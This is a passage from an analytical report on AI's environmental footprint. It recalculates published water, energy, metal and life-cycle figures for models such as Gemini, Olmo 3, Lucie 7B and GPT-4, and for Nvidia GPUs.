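Differences between the systems themselves probably account for much of the remaining gap. Mistral AI found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to model size, and Google may serve its median prompt with a fairly small model. Google also doesn't state the length of that prompt. Efficiency can also change quickly. Reversing the 33-fold fall to Google's 0.24 Wh gives 7.9 Wh for May 2024, which would have meant about 33 millilitres of water, including the water used to generate electricity. On a similar boundary, Google's service may therefore have been close to Mistral's figure only a year earlier. Part of that fall may have happened when a lighter model began serving the median prompt, since such a change makes the median jump.

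Mistral's energy use per response would settle much of this, but the company did not publish it, and outsiders cannot calculate it from the reported carbon emissions. Emissions of 1.14 grams per response could correspond to as much as 53 Wh on the French grid, at 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, but at most 3.3 Wh at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids that supply Google.

### OLMo and the cost of development

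Ai2 has also published the fullest account of the work that comes before a final training run. In their 2025 study, Morrison and colleagues recorded GPU power more than once a second on one server in each run and scaled the result up to all the servers. Morrison, Smith and Strubell did the same in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) for Olmo 3, a newer family that includes reasoning models.

| Water consumed (million litres) | OLMo models, 2025 study | Olmo 3, 2026 study |
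|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.92 | 2.51 |
| Development, including failed runs | 0.84 | 10.71 |
| Generating training data | Not listed | 2.62 |
| Making the hardware | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Total | 2.77 | 15.89 |

A developer who reported only Olmo 3's final training runs would have disclosed less than a sixth of the water used. Development took 82% of the GPU-hours, excluding data generation. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. They also cite Denain and Wu, who estimated from company finances that final runs take only 10% to 23% of research computing at three large AI companies. For Kyutai's Moshi, the final runs' share was under 4%. The ratio of the total to the final runs varies so much between projects that nobody could safely apply one laboratory's figure to another.

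Some of the extra computing goes into training models to reason. After the training stages that both versions share, finishing the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 127,000 litres of water, compared with 7,000 for the version that answers directly. Most of the 127,000 litres went on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many long answers and learns from the correct ones.

The growth between the two studies looks larger than it was. The 2025 study counted only the power drawn by GPUs, while the 2026 study multiplied GPU power by 1.74 to cover other computing equipment. Applying the same factor to the earlier total would raise it to about 4.8 million litres and cut the ratio between the two totals from 5.7 to 3.3. Development's share grew by more than Morrison and colleagues say, because they give the earlier share as about 50% of computing, while the figures published in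 2025 work out at 41% of GPU-hours and a third of the energy.

In both studies, all the operating water comes from electricity generation. The researchers set on-site use to zero because their data centre has closed-loop cooling without evaporation. For Olmo 3, they multiplied every kilowatt-hour by 1.29 litres, the factor for the Texas cluster, so the water figures are directly proportional to the energy figures. This factor fits the training, but they generated the training data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. Using the Texas values for both overheads and water exactly reproduces the 2.62 million litres reported for generating the data. With the US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, the total would be about 6.4 million litres.

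Two earlier models in the series show how much location matters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, reports water consumption of 202,000 litres for the 7-billion-parameter model, which ran in Texas, and 892,000 litres for the 13-billion-parameter model, which ran in Iowa at 3.10 litres per kilowatt-hour. The larger model used less than twice as much energy as the smaller one, and would have consumed about 400,000 litres in Texas.

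Morrison and colleagues conclude that water is mainly an infrastructure problem and that policy should address it through cooling systems and power stations rather than through AI workloads. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Their calculation treats water use as strictly proportional to energy use, so cancelling a tenth of the experiments would save as much water as making the electricity supply 10% less water-intensive.

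The hardware row is the least reliable. Nvidia does not publish how much water is used to make its GPUs, so the 2025 study used an estimate of a chip factory's water use per square centimetre of silicon, which gives about 100 litres per H100. That figure leaves out most of what goes into a server, including the memory and circuit boards.

### From the water meter to Lucie 7B

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, by Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, starts from water readings taken at the site where the model was trained. Lucie 7B is a French-led language model trained on Jean Zay, which the research centre IDRIS operates. The paper gives enough figures for a reader to trace how much of the site's water supply is attributed to this one model, and to redo the calculation.

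Jean Zay withdraws 3,000 cubic metres (3 million litres) of municipal water a year. Half evaporates and half goes to the sewer. At the 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour derived earlier, evaporating 1.5 million litres removes about 1 million kilowatt-hours of heat. The computing and storage equipment uses 16 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, so evaporation can account for only about 6% of the heat removed. This is plausible because the cooling loop runs warm, at 30°C to 36°C, and part of the heat goes to a district heating network.

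Léobet and colleagues report a WUE of 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour. They got it by dividing the evaporated water by all of the site's electricity, 21,864 megawatt-hours (MWh), but WUE is supposed to use only the electricity of the computing equipment. Computing and storage used 15,127 and 935 MWh, or 16,062 in all. The recalculated WUE is

1,500,000 litres ÷ 16,062,000 kWh = 0.09

Counting all incoming water, as the basic category of the international standard does, gives 0.19. That is below the 0.25 to 0.30 cited for French data centres, so the site still looks efficient, but by a much smaller margin.

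Next comes the allocation. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 11.39 million that Jean Zay's H100 section delivers in a year. Léobet and colleagues assigned the model 5% of the evaporated water, or 76 cubic metres. But the 1,500 cubic metres cool the whole site, and the H100 section accounts for only 10,299 of its 21,864 MWh, or 47%. Lucie's share should therefore be 5% of 47%:

0.0504 × 0.471 × 1,500 = 36 cubic metres

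Alternatively, allocating the water in proportion to computing and storage energy alone, of which the H100 section uses 53%, gives 40 cubic metres. The two results differ because the paper assigns the H100 section a lower cooling and power overhead than the site's average. By either method, the published figure is about twice what it should be.

Léobet and colleagues also give a water intensity for electricity of 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour, from the utility EDF, but leave it out of their headline figure. At that rate, Lucie's share of the H100 section's electricity, about 520 MWh, corresponds to about 450 cubic metres of water.

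| Lucie 7B and Jean Zay | Published | Recalculated here |
|---|---|---|
| WUE, evaporated water only | 0.07 L/kWh | 0.09 L/kWh |
| WUE, all incoming water | Not given | 0.19 L/kWh |
| On-site water for Lucie | 76 m³ | 36 m³ |
| Electricity water for Lucie | Not given | about 450 m³ |

The on-site error, though it doubles the figure, hardly affects the total of roughly 490 cubic metres, over 90% of which is electricity water.

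The recalculated figures also rest on several assumptions. Dividing by GPU-hours assumes that every GPU-hour uses the same amount of electricity. Jean Zay's average is 0.90 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, including overheads, while the final Olmo 3 runs, also on H100s, averaged an estimated 1.31. At that rate, the water attributed to Lucie's electricity would be nearer 650 cubic metres. Nobody metered the run itself. The electricity readings cover the last 273 days of 2025, after the consortium's paper introducing the finished model came out in March. A three-month run in winter might have evaporated much less water than the annual average implies. Léobet and colleagues acknowledge that they left out failed runs and preliminary experiments. They also list abiotic depletion as an indicator but do not calculate it.

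### What outsiders can check

Anyone could find the allocation error in the Lucie study because its inputs are public. The same is true of an error in the 2025 OLMo study, which lists 230 MWh for the 13-billion-parameter model. The technical report gives 257 MWh for the GPUs and a power usage effectiveness of 1.12, so the site's total should be 288 MWh. The 230 MWh figure seems to come from dividing by 1.12 instead of multiplying. The error does not affect the water figure.

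Google's study gives readers less information. They can repeat the last multiplication but cannot check the number of prompts, their length, the models or the sites. Mistral published its results without the energy data or inventory behind them, so readers depend on the reviewers Mistral chose. Their review offers some protection against mistakes, and more than Altman's blog post does.

Even with those limits, Google's measurement is good evidence that a large service can answer an ordinary text prompt using about a quarter of a watt-hour. For comparison, Elsworth and colleagues quote a range of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh from the EcoLogits calculator for a short response. An outside estimate in that range may be accurate for some other model or service, but it should no longer be used for a typical Gemini prompt.

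A company that buys AI services usually can't apply these figures to its own use. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) points out that developers' disclosures contain no factor that a third party can transfer to another model or region. For instance, a customer in Finland cannot use Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres to work out how much water a long coding task consumes on a different Gemini model.

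The figures are also averages, although Mistral describes its own as "marginal". *Scout* (2026), a framework for teaching programmers about AI's resource use, cautions that dividing up a facility's average use does not establish how much extra water one request causes. Google's 0.24 Wh includes energy used by machines that would have been idling anyway, and on a cool day an additional prompt may evaporate no water at the data centre. But a million additional prompts a day may require the operator to install more servers.

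## Chemical analysis of AI chips and the metals behind a training run

Developers measure electricity use and sometimes water use, but not the metal in their machines. A laboratory can measure that metal by dissolving an accelerator in acid and identifying the elements in the solution. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) used such an analysis of one Nvidia A100, a card released in 2020, to estimate how much metal went into training GPT-4. The card's main contents are well established, but the estimate for GPT-4 is much less certain.

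### Dissolving an A100

*More than Carbon*, a life cycle assessment by an overlapping team (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025), first used the laboratory results. The team took apart broken cards from cloud companies and separated them into five groups of components: the casing, the heatsink (a block of metal that draws heat off the chip), the printed circuit board, the GPU chip with its memory, and the power modules, which lower the incoming voltage and raise the current to as much as 1,000 amperes.

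*Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer et al., 2026) describes the procedure in most detail. The laboratory broke the parts into pieces smaller than 10 centimetres, heated them to 500°C for two hours to destroy the plastics, and ground the residue to grains of 20 to 200 micrometres. Between steps, it divided the material at random until 1.2 grams remained for each acid treatment. It then dissolved each 1.2-gram sample in 0.3-gram portions at 240°C and high pressure.

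The laboratory used three acid mixtures because no single mixture suits every element. It used nitric acid with hydrogen peroxide for silver, and aqua regia, which can dissolve gold, for most other metals. It used a mixture containing tetrafluoroboric acid for difficult elements such as silicon, tantalum and gallium.

The last step was optical emission spectroscopy. The instrument sprays the solution into an extremely hot gas, where each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. Comparing the brightness of that light with the brightness from solutions of known concentration gives the concentration of each element.

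The analysis found 32 elements. Adding up the published masses for each part gives these totals:

| Part | Measured elements (g) | Main elements |
|---|---|---|
| Heatsink | 1,325 | 98% copper |
| Circuit board | 148 | 47% copper, 28% iron |
| GPU chip and memory | 13 | 41% chromium, 29% silicon, 17% tin |
| Power modules | 11 | 53% copper, 19% iron |
| Whole card | 1,497 | 92% copper |

After copper, the most abundant elements are iron (46 grams), tin (20), silicon (13) and nickel (11). The four precious metals found (silver, palladium, platinum and gold) together weigh less than a gram, including 0.04 grams of gold.

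The copper figure is convincing because nearly all the copper is in one large, simple part. The figures for metals present in smaller amounts should be treated with more caution. About 70% of the gold appears in the heatsink, although *More than Carbon* associates gold mainly with connections on the circuit board. The initial screening method does not correct for interference between metals, which might affect the result for a sample that is almost pure copper. The text of *From FLOPs to Footprints* also gives a beryllium mass a thousand times smaller than the one in its composition table.

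Lees-Perasso and colleagues weighed the card at 1,509 grams, so the total leaves only 12 grams for everything the method cannot measure, including plastics, carbon and oxygen. That is very little for a card with a resin circuit board. The laboratory's percentages may describe the burnt residue rather than the original parts. If so, they somewhat overstate the metal content of the board, but the effect on the card's total would be small.

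### What "90% heavy metals" means

Falk and colleagues summarise the card as approximately 90% heavy metals. "Heavy metal" usually refers to density, often with a threshold of about 5 grams per cubic centimetre, and includes copper, iron and tin as well as lead and cadmium. About 98% of the measured mass meets that threshold. The percentage does not measure toxicity, since a cast-iron pan would also be almost entirely heavy metal.

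The paper separately marks 11 elements as toxic or hazardous to extract and process, and these make up 93% of the card's mass. But copper alone accounts for almost 99% of that marked mass. Copper mining can pollute water, and dissolved copper is harmful at high enough concentrations, but it is misleading to count a kilogram of copper the same as a kilogram of cadmium, because the drinking-water limits quoted in the paper are 2,000 micrograms per litre for copper and 3 for cadmium.

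Dividing each metal's mass by its limit gives the volume of water needed to dilute it to that limit, which is a rough guide to how much difference this makes. For one card, the copper would need about 690,000 litres, the chromium 280,000 and the lead 66,000. Chromium is only 0.4% of the card's mass, but it would need two-fifths as much water as the copper. These volumes do not predict actual pollution, because a solid heatsink does not dissolve in river water.

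### From computation to cards

To get from one card to a trained model, Falk and colleagues estimate the model's total computation and divide it by the amount one card can do before it wears out. The computation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is a standard approximation: about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

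An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, or 9.8 × 10²¹ in a year without interruption. If L is the card's lifetime in years and U is the share of that peak speed achieved in training, then

Cards = C ÷ (9.8 × 10²¹ × L × U)

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so the paper uses an outside estimate of 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which gives 1.73 × 10²⁵ operations. The training run would use up 8,800 cards if each lasted one year and ran at 20% of peak speed, or 1,174 if each lasted three years and ran at 50%. Multiplying the number of cards by the mass of each metal in one card gives the total mass of that metal.

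| Card life | Share of peak speed | Cards | All elements (tonnes) | Marked as toxic (tonnes) | Marked as toxic, without copper (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 8,800 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 165 |
| 1 year | 35% | 5,029 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 94 |
| 3 years | 50% | 1,174 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 22 |
| 5 years | 60% | 587 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11 |

The paper's abstract reports that 1,174 to 8,800 cards correspond to up to 7 tonnes of toxic elements. The table, however, shows that 7 tonnes is the figure for 5,029 cards, and that 8,800 cards would contain about 12 tonnes. Copper accounts for all but 94 kilograms of the 7 tonnes. The remainder includes about 3.3 kilograms of lead and 22 grams of cadmium.

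According to the abstract, raising the share of peak speed from 20% to 60% and extending card life from one to three years would also cut the number of cards by up to 93% when combined. But tripling both divides the number by nine, a cut of 89%. The 93% comes from a case in the body of the paper where cards last five years.

The results for other models contain smaller errors. The best case for Mistral Large 2 should be 101 cards, not 151, and the computation listed for Pythia is ten times too high, although its card count is right.

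### How uncertain the GPT-4 figure is

The published range reflects different assumptions about only the card's lifetime and speed. The amount of computation is also highly uncertain, and Falk and colleagues list five possible values for GPT-4's active parameter count, from 17 billion to 440 billion. Applying the same lifetimes and speeds to all five widens the range to between 90 and about 17,400 cards.

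Reports about the actual run provide a partial check. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, which comes to the 57 million GPU-hours given earlier. If each card ran continuously for a year before being replaced, the run would use up about 6,500 cards, 29% more than the 5,029 that the formula gives at the reported 35% of peak speed. The two figures would match if the cards had run at 27% of peak speed, or if the model had needed more computation than the formula assumes. They are close enough to support the middle of the published range, although the reports are unofficial too.

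The formula assumes that cards train the model one at a time, each running until it fails. Developers actually use many cards at once, and training GPT-4 on one card at a time would have taken thousands of years. The assumption is still workable because using 25,000 cards for about a quarter of a year consumes as many card-years as using 6,500 cards for a whole year. The result is best read as a number of card lifetimes. The 25,000 cards used for GPT-4 contained about 37 tonnes of metal, and presumably had most of their working life left for other jobs when the run ended.

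For the same reason, the paper's claim that one training run "requires the extraction and eventual disposal" of 7 tonnes of toxic materials is misleading. The cards also did other work, so the run is responsible for only a share of their metal. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, uses the same A100 data but assigns its training runs only a share of the cards' material.

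The formula assumes that cards never sit idle. If they were in use only 60% of the time, as in the Moshi assessment, and were still replaced at the same age, each would deliver less computation and the run would account for two-thirds more cards.

### How long a card lasts

GPU lifetime affects the result as much as speed does, and the evidence for a lifetime of one to three years is weak. Falk and colleagues cite Meta's report that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions during Llama 3 training. That is a share of interruptions, not a failure rate, and some of those GPUs may have needed only a repair or restart. They also cite an anonymous Google engineer and a study of 18,688 GPUs in a supercomputer, in which failures clustered at around 2.8 years.

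Lees-Perasso and colleagues call that supercomputer a very particular case and say no reference study establishes an average life for AI cards. People in the industry told them two to four years, and they chose three. They attribute short lives mainly to rapid technical change and heavy investment, so owners may be retiring cards that still work. In early 2026 they also reported that A100s were still in use nearly six years after the card's release, though some of those cards will have been made later.

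The estimate would be much lower if the cards lasted longer. The online calculator from Falk and colleagues accepts lifetimes of up to ten years. At ten years and 60% of peak speed, GPT-4 would account for 294 cards, a thirtieth of the highest published figure.

### One card from 2020

The heatsink makes up about 88% of the A100's mass, but Lees-Perasso and colleagues found an average of 53% across seven cards, so this A100 is unusually rich in copper. Liquid-cooled cards have no conventional heatsink. Without its heatsink, the A100 would contain about 170 grams of measured elements instead of 1,497, although a liquid-cooled server needs its own metal plates and pipes.

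Newer cards also do more computation per kilogram. The H100, which replaced the A100, weighs 1.69 kilograms, 12% more than its predecessor. Nvidia rates it at about 990 trillion operations per second, more than three times the A100's speed. If both cards last equally long and run at the same share of their peak speed, the H100 needs about 65% less mass for the same computation. Applying the A100's figures to a model trained in 2026 could therefore greatly overstate the metal used per operation, even though total computation has grown.

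The same French study provides more chemical data, from samples of a second version of the A100, the GH200 (which combines an H100 chip with an ordinary processor) and the chassis that holds four GH200s. It also dismantled five other cards without chemical analysis. This is a better basis for comparing designs, but all eight cards are Nvidia's, and none belongs to the Blackwell generation that followed the H100.

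### The rest of the data centre

Falk and colleagues count only the cards and describe their totals as lower bounds. They leave out servers, racks, networking, storage, cooling and power equipment, which they expect would increase the footprint substantially. Lees-Perasso and colleagues also study only the card but warn that an assessment of a whole model must include the other equipment.

The server is the easiest item to add to the count. Nvidia lists its DGX A100 server, which holds eight of the cards, at up to 123 kilograms. The cards account for about 12 kilograms of that, or a tenth. If owners scrapped each server along with its cards, the 5,029-card case would add 70 tonnes of server equipment to the 7.5 tonnes of cards. That is an upper estimate, because some servers and many of their parts can outlast a card. GreenIT (2025), a French group that studies the impact of computing, estimates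 that AI servers last a third to a fifth as long as other servers.

Much of a server's extra mass is ordinary structural metal, but some of its small parts contribute significantly to mineral depletion. The GH200 chassis has a mineral depletion score about equal to that of the four cards it can hold, and 87% of its manufacturing score comes from the connectors that link them. The study lists the chassis's weight as 1.509 kilograms, the same as the A100's to the gram, which is probably a copying error. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that making the power supplies, along with the GPUs and memory, was a major source of resource depletion for the servers used to develop Moshi.

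The equipment outside the servers needs its own inventory, because counting only accelerators leaves out its materials. Network switches contain circuit boards and chips, and the cables between them contain copper or glass fibre. Transformers and power cables add copper and steel, backup batteries contain lead or lithium, and chillers and dry coolers use copper, aluminium and steel. Most of the heavy items would not need chemical analysis, since purchase records and manufacturers' parts lists could supply the masses.

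The building is heavier still, but it also lasts much longer. Suppose a data centre contains 10,000 tonnes of concrete and steel and stands for 30 years. A training run that occupied all of it for 95 days would be assigned 0.87% of that mass, or about 87 tonnes, which is over ten times the mass of the cards in the 5,029-card case. A single total in tonnes would therefore mostly measure concrete and show almost nothing about electronics, so inventories should list each material separately.

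### Elements with concentrated supply

A manufacturer may need only traces of an element but be unable to make its product without it. Electronics firms, for example, use gallium in some power chips and tantalum in capacitors, which are small components that store charge. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium and has required export licences for it since 2023. Much of the world's tantalum comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda.

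Neither element appears among the 32 found in the A100, even though one of the three acid treatments was meant to detect them. They may be absent from this card or present in amounts too small to measure. By contrast, *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* lists tantalum, mercury and hexavalent chromium among the contents of accelerator circuit boards. The A100's composition table does not list mercury either, although the accompanying text implies that the laboratory found some. The table includes chromium, but this kind of spectroscopy measures an element's total amount and cannot identify the more toxic hexavalent form.

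Other parts of a server may still contain gallium or tantalum, and a factory can use an element that hardly remains in the finished product. The laboratory did find small amounts of other metals with concentrated supply. In the 5,029-card case, these come to about 1 kilogram of palladium, 430 grams of antimony and 80 grams of cobalt. These quantities are tiny compared with world production, but a shortage could still stop a factory that had no substitute.

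### Ore, mining damage and recovery

At the global average rock-to-metal ratios given earlier, the A100's 1,374 grams of copper correspond to about 700 kilograms of rock, and its 0.04 grams of gold to another 130 kilograms. Together, this rock weighs over 500 times as much as the card. The estimate for gold is doubtful because the measurement it relies on is doubtful.

Factories also waste some metal, which never reaches the finished card. To allow for this, Lees-Perasso and colleagues added 0%, 5% or 30% to the measured mass of each metal according to its price, assuming that manufacturers waste less of the expensive ones. This assumption is reasonable, but the laboratory could not test it. The metal totals in *From FLOPs to Footprints* leave out losses in refining and manufacturing.

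A composition table cannot show which mine supplied the metal, how the mine handled its waste or who lived downstream, so mining the metal for two chemically identical heatsinks could have caused very different damage.

How easily a metal can be recovered depends on how a part is built as well as what it contains. A heatsink that is 98% copper should be easy to recycle once removed, but the palladium should be harder to recover because it is spread in traces through every part of the card. Counting the whole mass as newly mined and eventually discarded ignores both the recycled metal that may go into the card and the metal that may be recovered from it. Chemical analysis cannot determine whether the copper came from ore or scrap, or whether anyone will recover it.

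## Life cycle assessments of AI hardware

A life cycle assessment of an accelerator covers the energy, water and chemicals used to make it, as well as the elements it contains, which a chemical analysis can list. For AI hardware, carbon scores from different studies agree fairly well. Mineral scores agree much less, and hardly anyone has published manufacturing water use in plain litres.

### From an inventory to a score

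Falk and colleagues carried out the most complete assessment of a single accelerator, the Nvidia A100, in *More than Carbon*. They began with a bill of materials, which gives the mass of each part and the area of each piece of silicon. To measure some of the smaller chips, they dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid.

They then matched each part to a process in a commercial database, which assigns set amounts of electricity, water and industrial gases to, for example, each square centimetre of finished chip. Where the laboratory's spectroscopy had measured a metal, they used the measured quantity instead of the database's. The database licence forbids them to publish the background data, so readers can check the measurements but not the data on factory processes.

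The result is a long inventory of substances taken from or released into the environment. Each impact category converts this inventory into a score using its own set of weights, which for abiotic depletion reflect scarcity. For climate change, a kilogram of carbon dioxide has a weight of 1 and a kilogram of methane nearly 30. The score for mineral depletion depends heavily on the weight assigned to gold. Van Oers and colleagues give gold a weight of about 1,000, at which the A100's 0.04 grams of gold would score 0.04 kg Sb eq. But Falk and colleagues' score for making the entire card is only 0.006 kg Sb eq, so the European method they followed must assign gold a far lower weight.

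They assigned each training run a share of the cards' impact by GPU-hours, as in the Moshi assessment, but assumed that a card runs continuously for three years (26,280 hours). Making, shipping and disposing of one card emits 141 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. The language model BLOOM took 1.08 million GPU-hours to train, so its share is about 5.8 tonnes. For GPT-4's estimated 57 million GPU-hours, manufacturing the cards causes about 13 kg Sb eq of mineral depletion, and electricity raises the total to about 18 kg. Mistral reported about 36 times as much, 660 kg Sb eq, for a smaller model, perhaps because it used different weights and a wider boundary.

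### Which impacts come from use and which from manufacturing

Falk and colleagues calculated the impacts of training GPT-4 in Iowa across 16 categories. Electricity use dominates ten of them, including climate change (97%), fossil fuel depletion (96%) and water use (86%). Manufacturing accounts for most of the cancer-related toxicity (94%), nutrient pollution of fresh water (eutrophication, 81%) and mineral depletion (71%). Manufacturing dominates six categories according to the abstract, but the results section lists it as substantial in four.

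The split between manufacturing and use depends on the grid. With French electricity, which is mostly nuclear, manufacturing's share of mineral depletion rises to 85%, while the use phase still causes 87% of the climate impact. Manufacturing's share of freshwater eutrophication falls, with about 90% of the impact coming from electricity in the French data from Lees-Perasso and colleagues.

Manufacturing's share of the water impact also depends on whether a card is used for training or inference. Lees-Perasso and colleagues assume that an A100 draws 400 watts in training but only 125 in inference. For a card that runs inference in France for three years, manufacturing causes 51% of the water impact, so leaving out embodied water would roughly halve the total.

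These water scores are in cubic metres equivalent, a unit that weights each cubic metre of water by how scarce water is where the process takes place. French electricity scores 17.6 litres equivalent per kilowatt-hour in this study, about 20 times the 0.86 litres that the utility EDF gives. The A100's manufacturing score of 60 cubic metres equivalent therefore does not mean that factories used 60,000 litres to make it.

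The toxicity scores need even more careful interpretation. They are measured in potential extra cases of disease across the whole human population, and Falk and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be used to identify which communities bear the risk. The heatsink accounts for 91% of the cancer-related score for manufacturing, mostly because of copper mining and processing.

To compare impact categories, they divided each score by one person's share of an annual ecological limit. Training GPT-4 used the yearly climate budget of 11,522 people and the yearly mineral budget of 678. This suggests that climate change is the larger problem, but the mineral budget has a weaker basis. None of the nine planetary boundaries that Lees-Perasso and colleagues list covers minerals, so the European researchers who supplied the budgets must have set the mineral limit on other grounds.

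### Why better data changed one score and not another

Using measured quantities of metal instead of the database's raised the A100's estimated carbon footprint by 1.77% and its estimated mineral depletion by 32.8%. More than 80% of the card's manufacturing carbon comes from the main chip and its memory, because chip factories use so much electricity. The database calculates this carbon from the area of silicon, so correcting the grams of copper or gold hardly affects it. Mineral depletion is a weighted sum of those grams, so the correction changes it directly.

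The small change in carbon does not show how uncertain the carbon figure is, because the laboratory work tested only the metals, and the most important carbon assumptions were about the factory. When Falk and colleagues recalculated the chip and memory with a database from imec, a Belgian semiconductor research centre, the carbon figure differed by about 50%.

The 33% rise in mineral depletion may depend on a doubtful measurement. Lees-Perasso and colleagues also assessed the GH200's metal casing. The A100's heatsink scores about three times as high as that casing on cancer toxicity, land use and freshwater eutrophication, which would make sense if the heatsink contained three times as much copper. But it scores six times as high on mineral depletion, so something other than copper seems to cause about half of its mineral score. That half is larger than the entire 33% rise. One possible cause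 is the gold that the laboratory unexpectedly reported in the heatsink. A second analysis of the heatsink alone could settle this cheaply.

### Eight cards compared

ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) is the English edition of the study by Lees-Perasso and colleagues. It covers eight cards and provides a model for estimating others, which the researchers applied to the H100. The scores below cover manufacturing only.

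| Card | Carbon (kg CO₂e) | Mineral depletion (kg Sb eq) | Water (m³ eq, weighted by scarcity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 65 | 0.0047 | 31 |
| RTX A4500 | 100 | 0.0043 | 30 |
| Titan RTX | 123 | 0.0057 | 38 |
| A100, PCIe version | 121 | 0.0035 | 50 |
| A100, SXM version | 126 | 0.0061 | 60 |
| H100 (modelled) | 235 | 0.0089 | 95 |
| GH200 | 286 | 0.0270 | 107 |

The two versions of the A100 differ by only 4% in carbon footprint, but the SXM version, which has the heavy copper heatsink, scores 74% higher on mineral depletion. The two measures diverge more in the GH200, where high-speed connectors account for 64% of the mineral depletion score but less than 0.5% of the carbon footprint. An engineer trying to reduce the card's carbon footprint would have no reason to examine the connectors.

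Water follows carbon more closely, at between 0.30 and 0.48 cubic metres equivalent per kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent for every card in the table. This is weak evidence that carbon could stand in for water, because the database calculates much of both from the area of silicon, and the agreement may reflect that method more than what happens in the factories.

The summary gives a range of 60 to 150 kilograms for the cards' embodied carbon. This excludes the GH200, which reaches 318 kilograms with shipping and disposal. The conclusion of the French edition gives a range of 60 to 320. The component data is also worth checking against the totals before reuse, because the French edition's rows for the PCIe version of the A100 add up to 73 kilograms rather than 121 and match the totals for the GTX 1080 Ti.

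Lees-Perasso and colleagues warn that the databases omit the extra refining needed for very pure electronic materials and do not reflect recent chips that stack more layers of silicon. Both gaps would make the scores too low.

### What manufacturers disclose

Google and Nvidia know far more about their own hardware than outsiders can learn by taking it apart. Their published assessments cover only carbon.

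*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, a study by Google researchers, reports embodied emissions of 386 to 1,101 kilograms per chip across five generations of TPU. These figures are much higher than the A100's 141 kilograms, partly because they include more sources of emissions. The highest figure, for the TPU v5p, consists of 585 kilograms from making and transporting the TPU hardware, 299 from the host computer and 218 from building the data centre. The study leaves out racks and networking equipment.

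The researchers combined imec's model of a chip factory with confidential figures such as chip sizes and the share of chips that work. They published the results but withheld many of these inputs. They pointed out that total manufacturing emissions do not by themselves reveal a design. The same argument would apply to totals for water use or mineral depletion.

Nvidia has published carbon footprints for two circuit boards, each holding eight GPUs. Its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms of CO2 equivalent for the board, or 164 per GPU. For the newer HGX B200, Nvidia gives 2,274 kilograms, or 284 per GPU. An outside reviewer checked both footprints. Memory is the largest contributor, at 42% of the H100 board's footprint and 49% of the B200's.

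The embodied carbon of a board rose by 73% between generations, yet Nvidia advertises a 24% reduction. The reduction is per unit of computation, from 0.66 to 0.50 grams per billion billion operations, because the new board is 2.3 times as fast. A buyer who needs a fixed amount of computation therefore causes fewer embodied emissions with the new boards, but one who replaces boards one for one causes more.

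The figures of 0.66 and 0.50 are also very optimistic. Dividing each board's footprint by its figure gives roughly the number of operations the board could perform running nonstop for four years at its highest listed speed, which applies only when the chip can skip part of the arithmetic. A board that averaged a fifth of that speed would have five times the embodied carbon per operation. The 24% comparison would still hold, provided both boards fell short by the same proportion.

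Neither summary reports water or minerals, although Nvidia has some of the data. Its suppliers provided the material composition of components that make up over 90% of each board's weight. Nvidia also says in its fiscal 2026 sustainability report that since 2014 it has expected its main chip manufacturers to report their water use annually. Readers cannot calculate water and material use from the carbon totals, because a kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent may come from a factory's electricity or from copper smelting, which involve very different amounts of water and metal.

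### Estimating a card from its chip and memory

Most accelerators have no assessment of their own. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat estimate the manufacturing impact of 174 Nvidia workstation cards from the area of the main chip and the amount of memory:

Card = chip area × impact per cm² + memory ÷ 1.876 GB per cm² × impact per cm² + constant

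The constant covers the casing, heatsink, circuit board and transport. An H100 has a chip of 8.14 square centimetres and 80 gigabytes of memory, which the model treats as 42.6 square centimetres of silicon.

| Part | Carbon (kg CO₂e) | Mineral depletion (kg Sb eq) |
|---|---|---|
| Main chip | 8.14 × 1.97 = 16 | 8.14 × 0.00000058 = 0.000005 |
| Memory | 42.6 × 3.45 = 147 | 42.6 × 0.000000095 = 0.000004 |
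| Constant | 33 | 0.006050 |
| Total | 197 | 0.006059 |

The paper itself gives 225 kilograms for the H100, which corresponds to about 96 gigabytes of memory rather than 80.

The constant makes up 99.8% of the mineral score. It comes from the A100, and the model applies it to every card from 2013 onwards. The paper reports that mineral depletion per card stayed roughly flat over those years, but the model could hardly have produced any other result, because a card with twice the silicon would score only 0.15% higher.

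Lees-Perasso and colleagues' scores range from 0.0025 kg Sb eq for the small L4 card to 0.0270 for the GH200, which does not support a flat trend. Their model puts the H100 at 0.0089, almost 50% higher than the figure above. The comparison in Morand and colleagues' paper shows differences of up to 59%, although its text gives the maximum as 7.5%.

The two constants also seem to describe different cards. Morand and colleagues say that both come from the A100, and the mineral constant does equal the A100's total, including its chip. But the carbon constant of 33.381 kilograms exactly matches the combined carbon footprint of the casing, heatsink, circuit board and transport of the modelled H100. Adding up the same four items for the H100 would give a mineral constant of 0.0084, which is 39% higher than the one they report.

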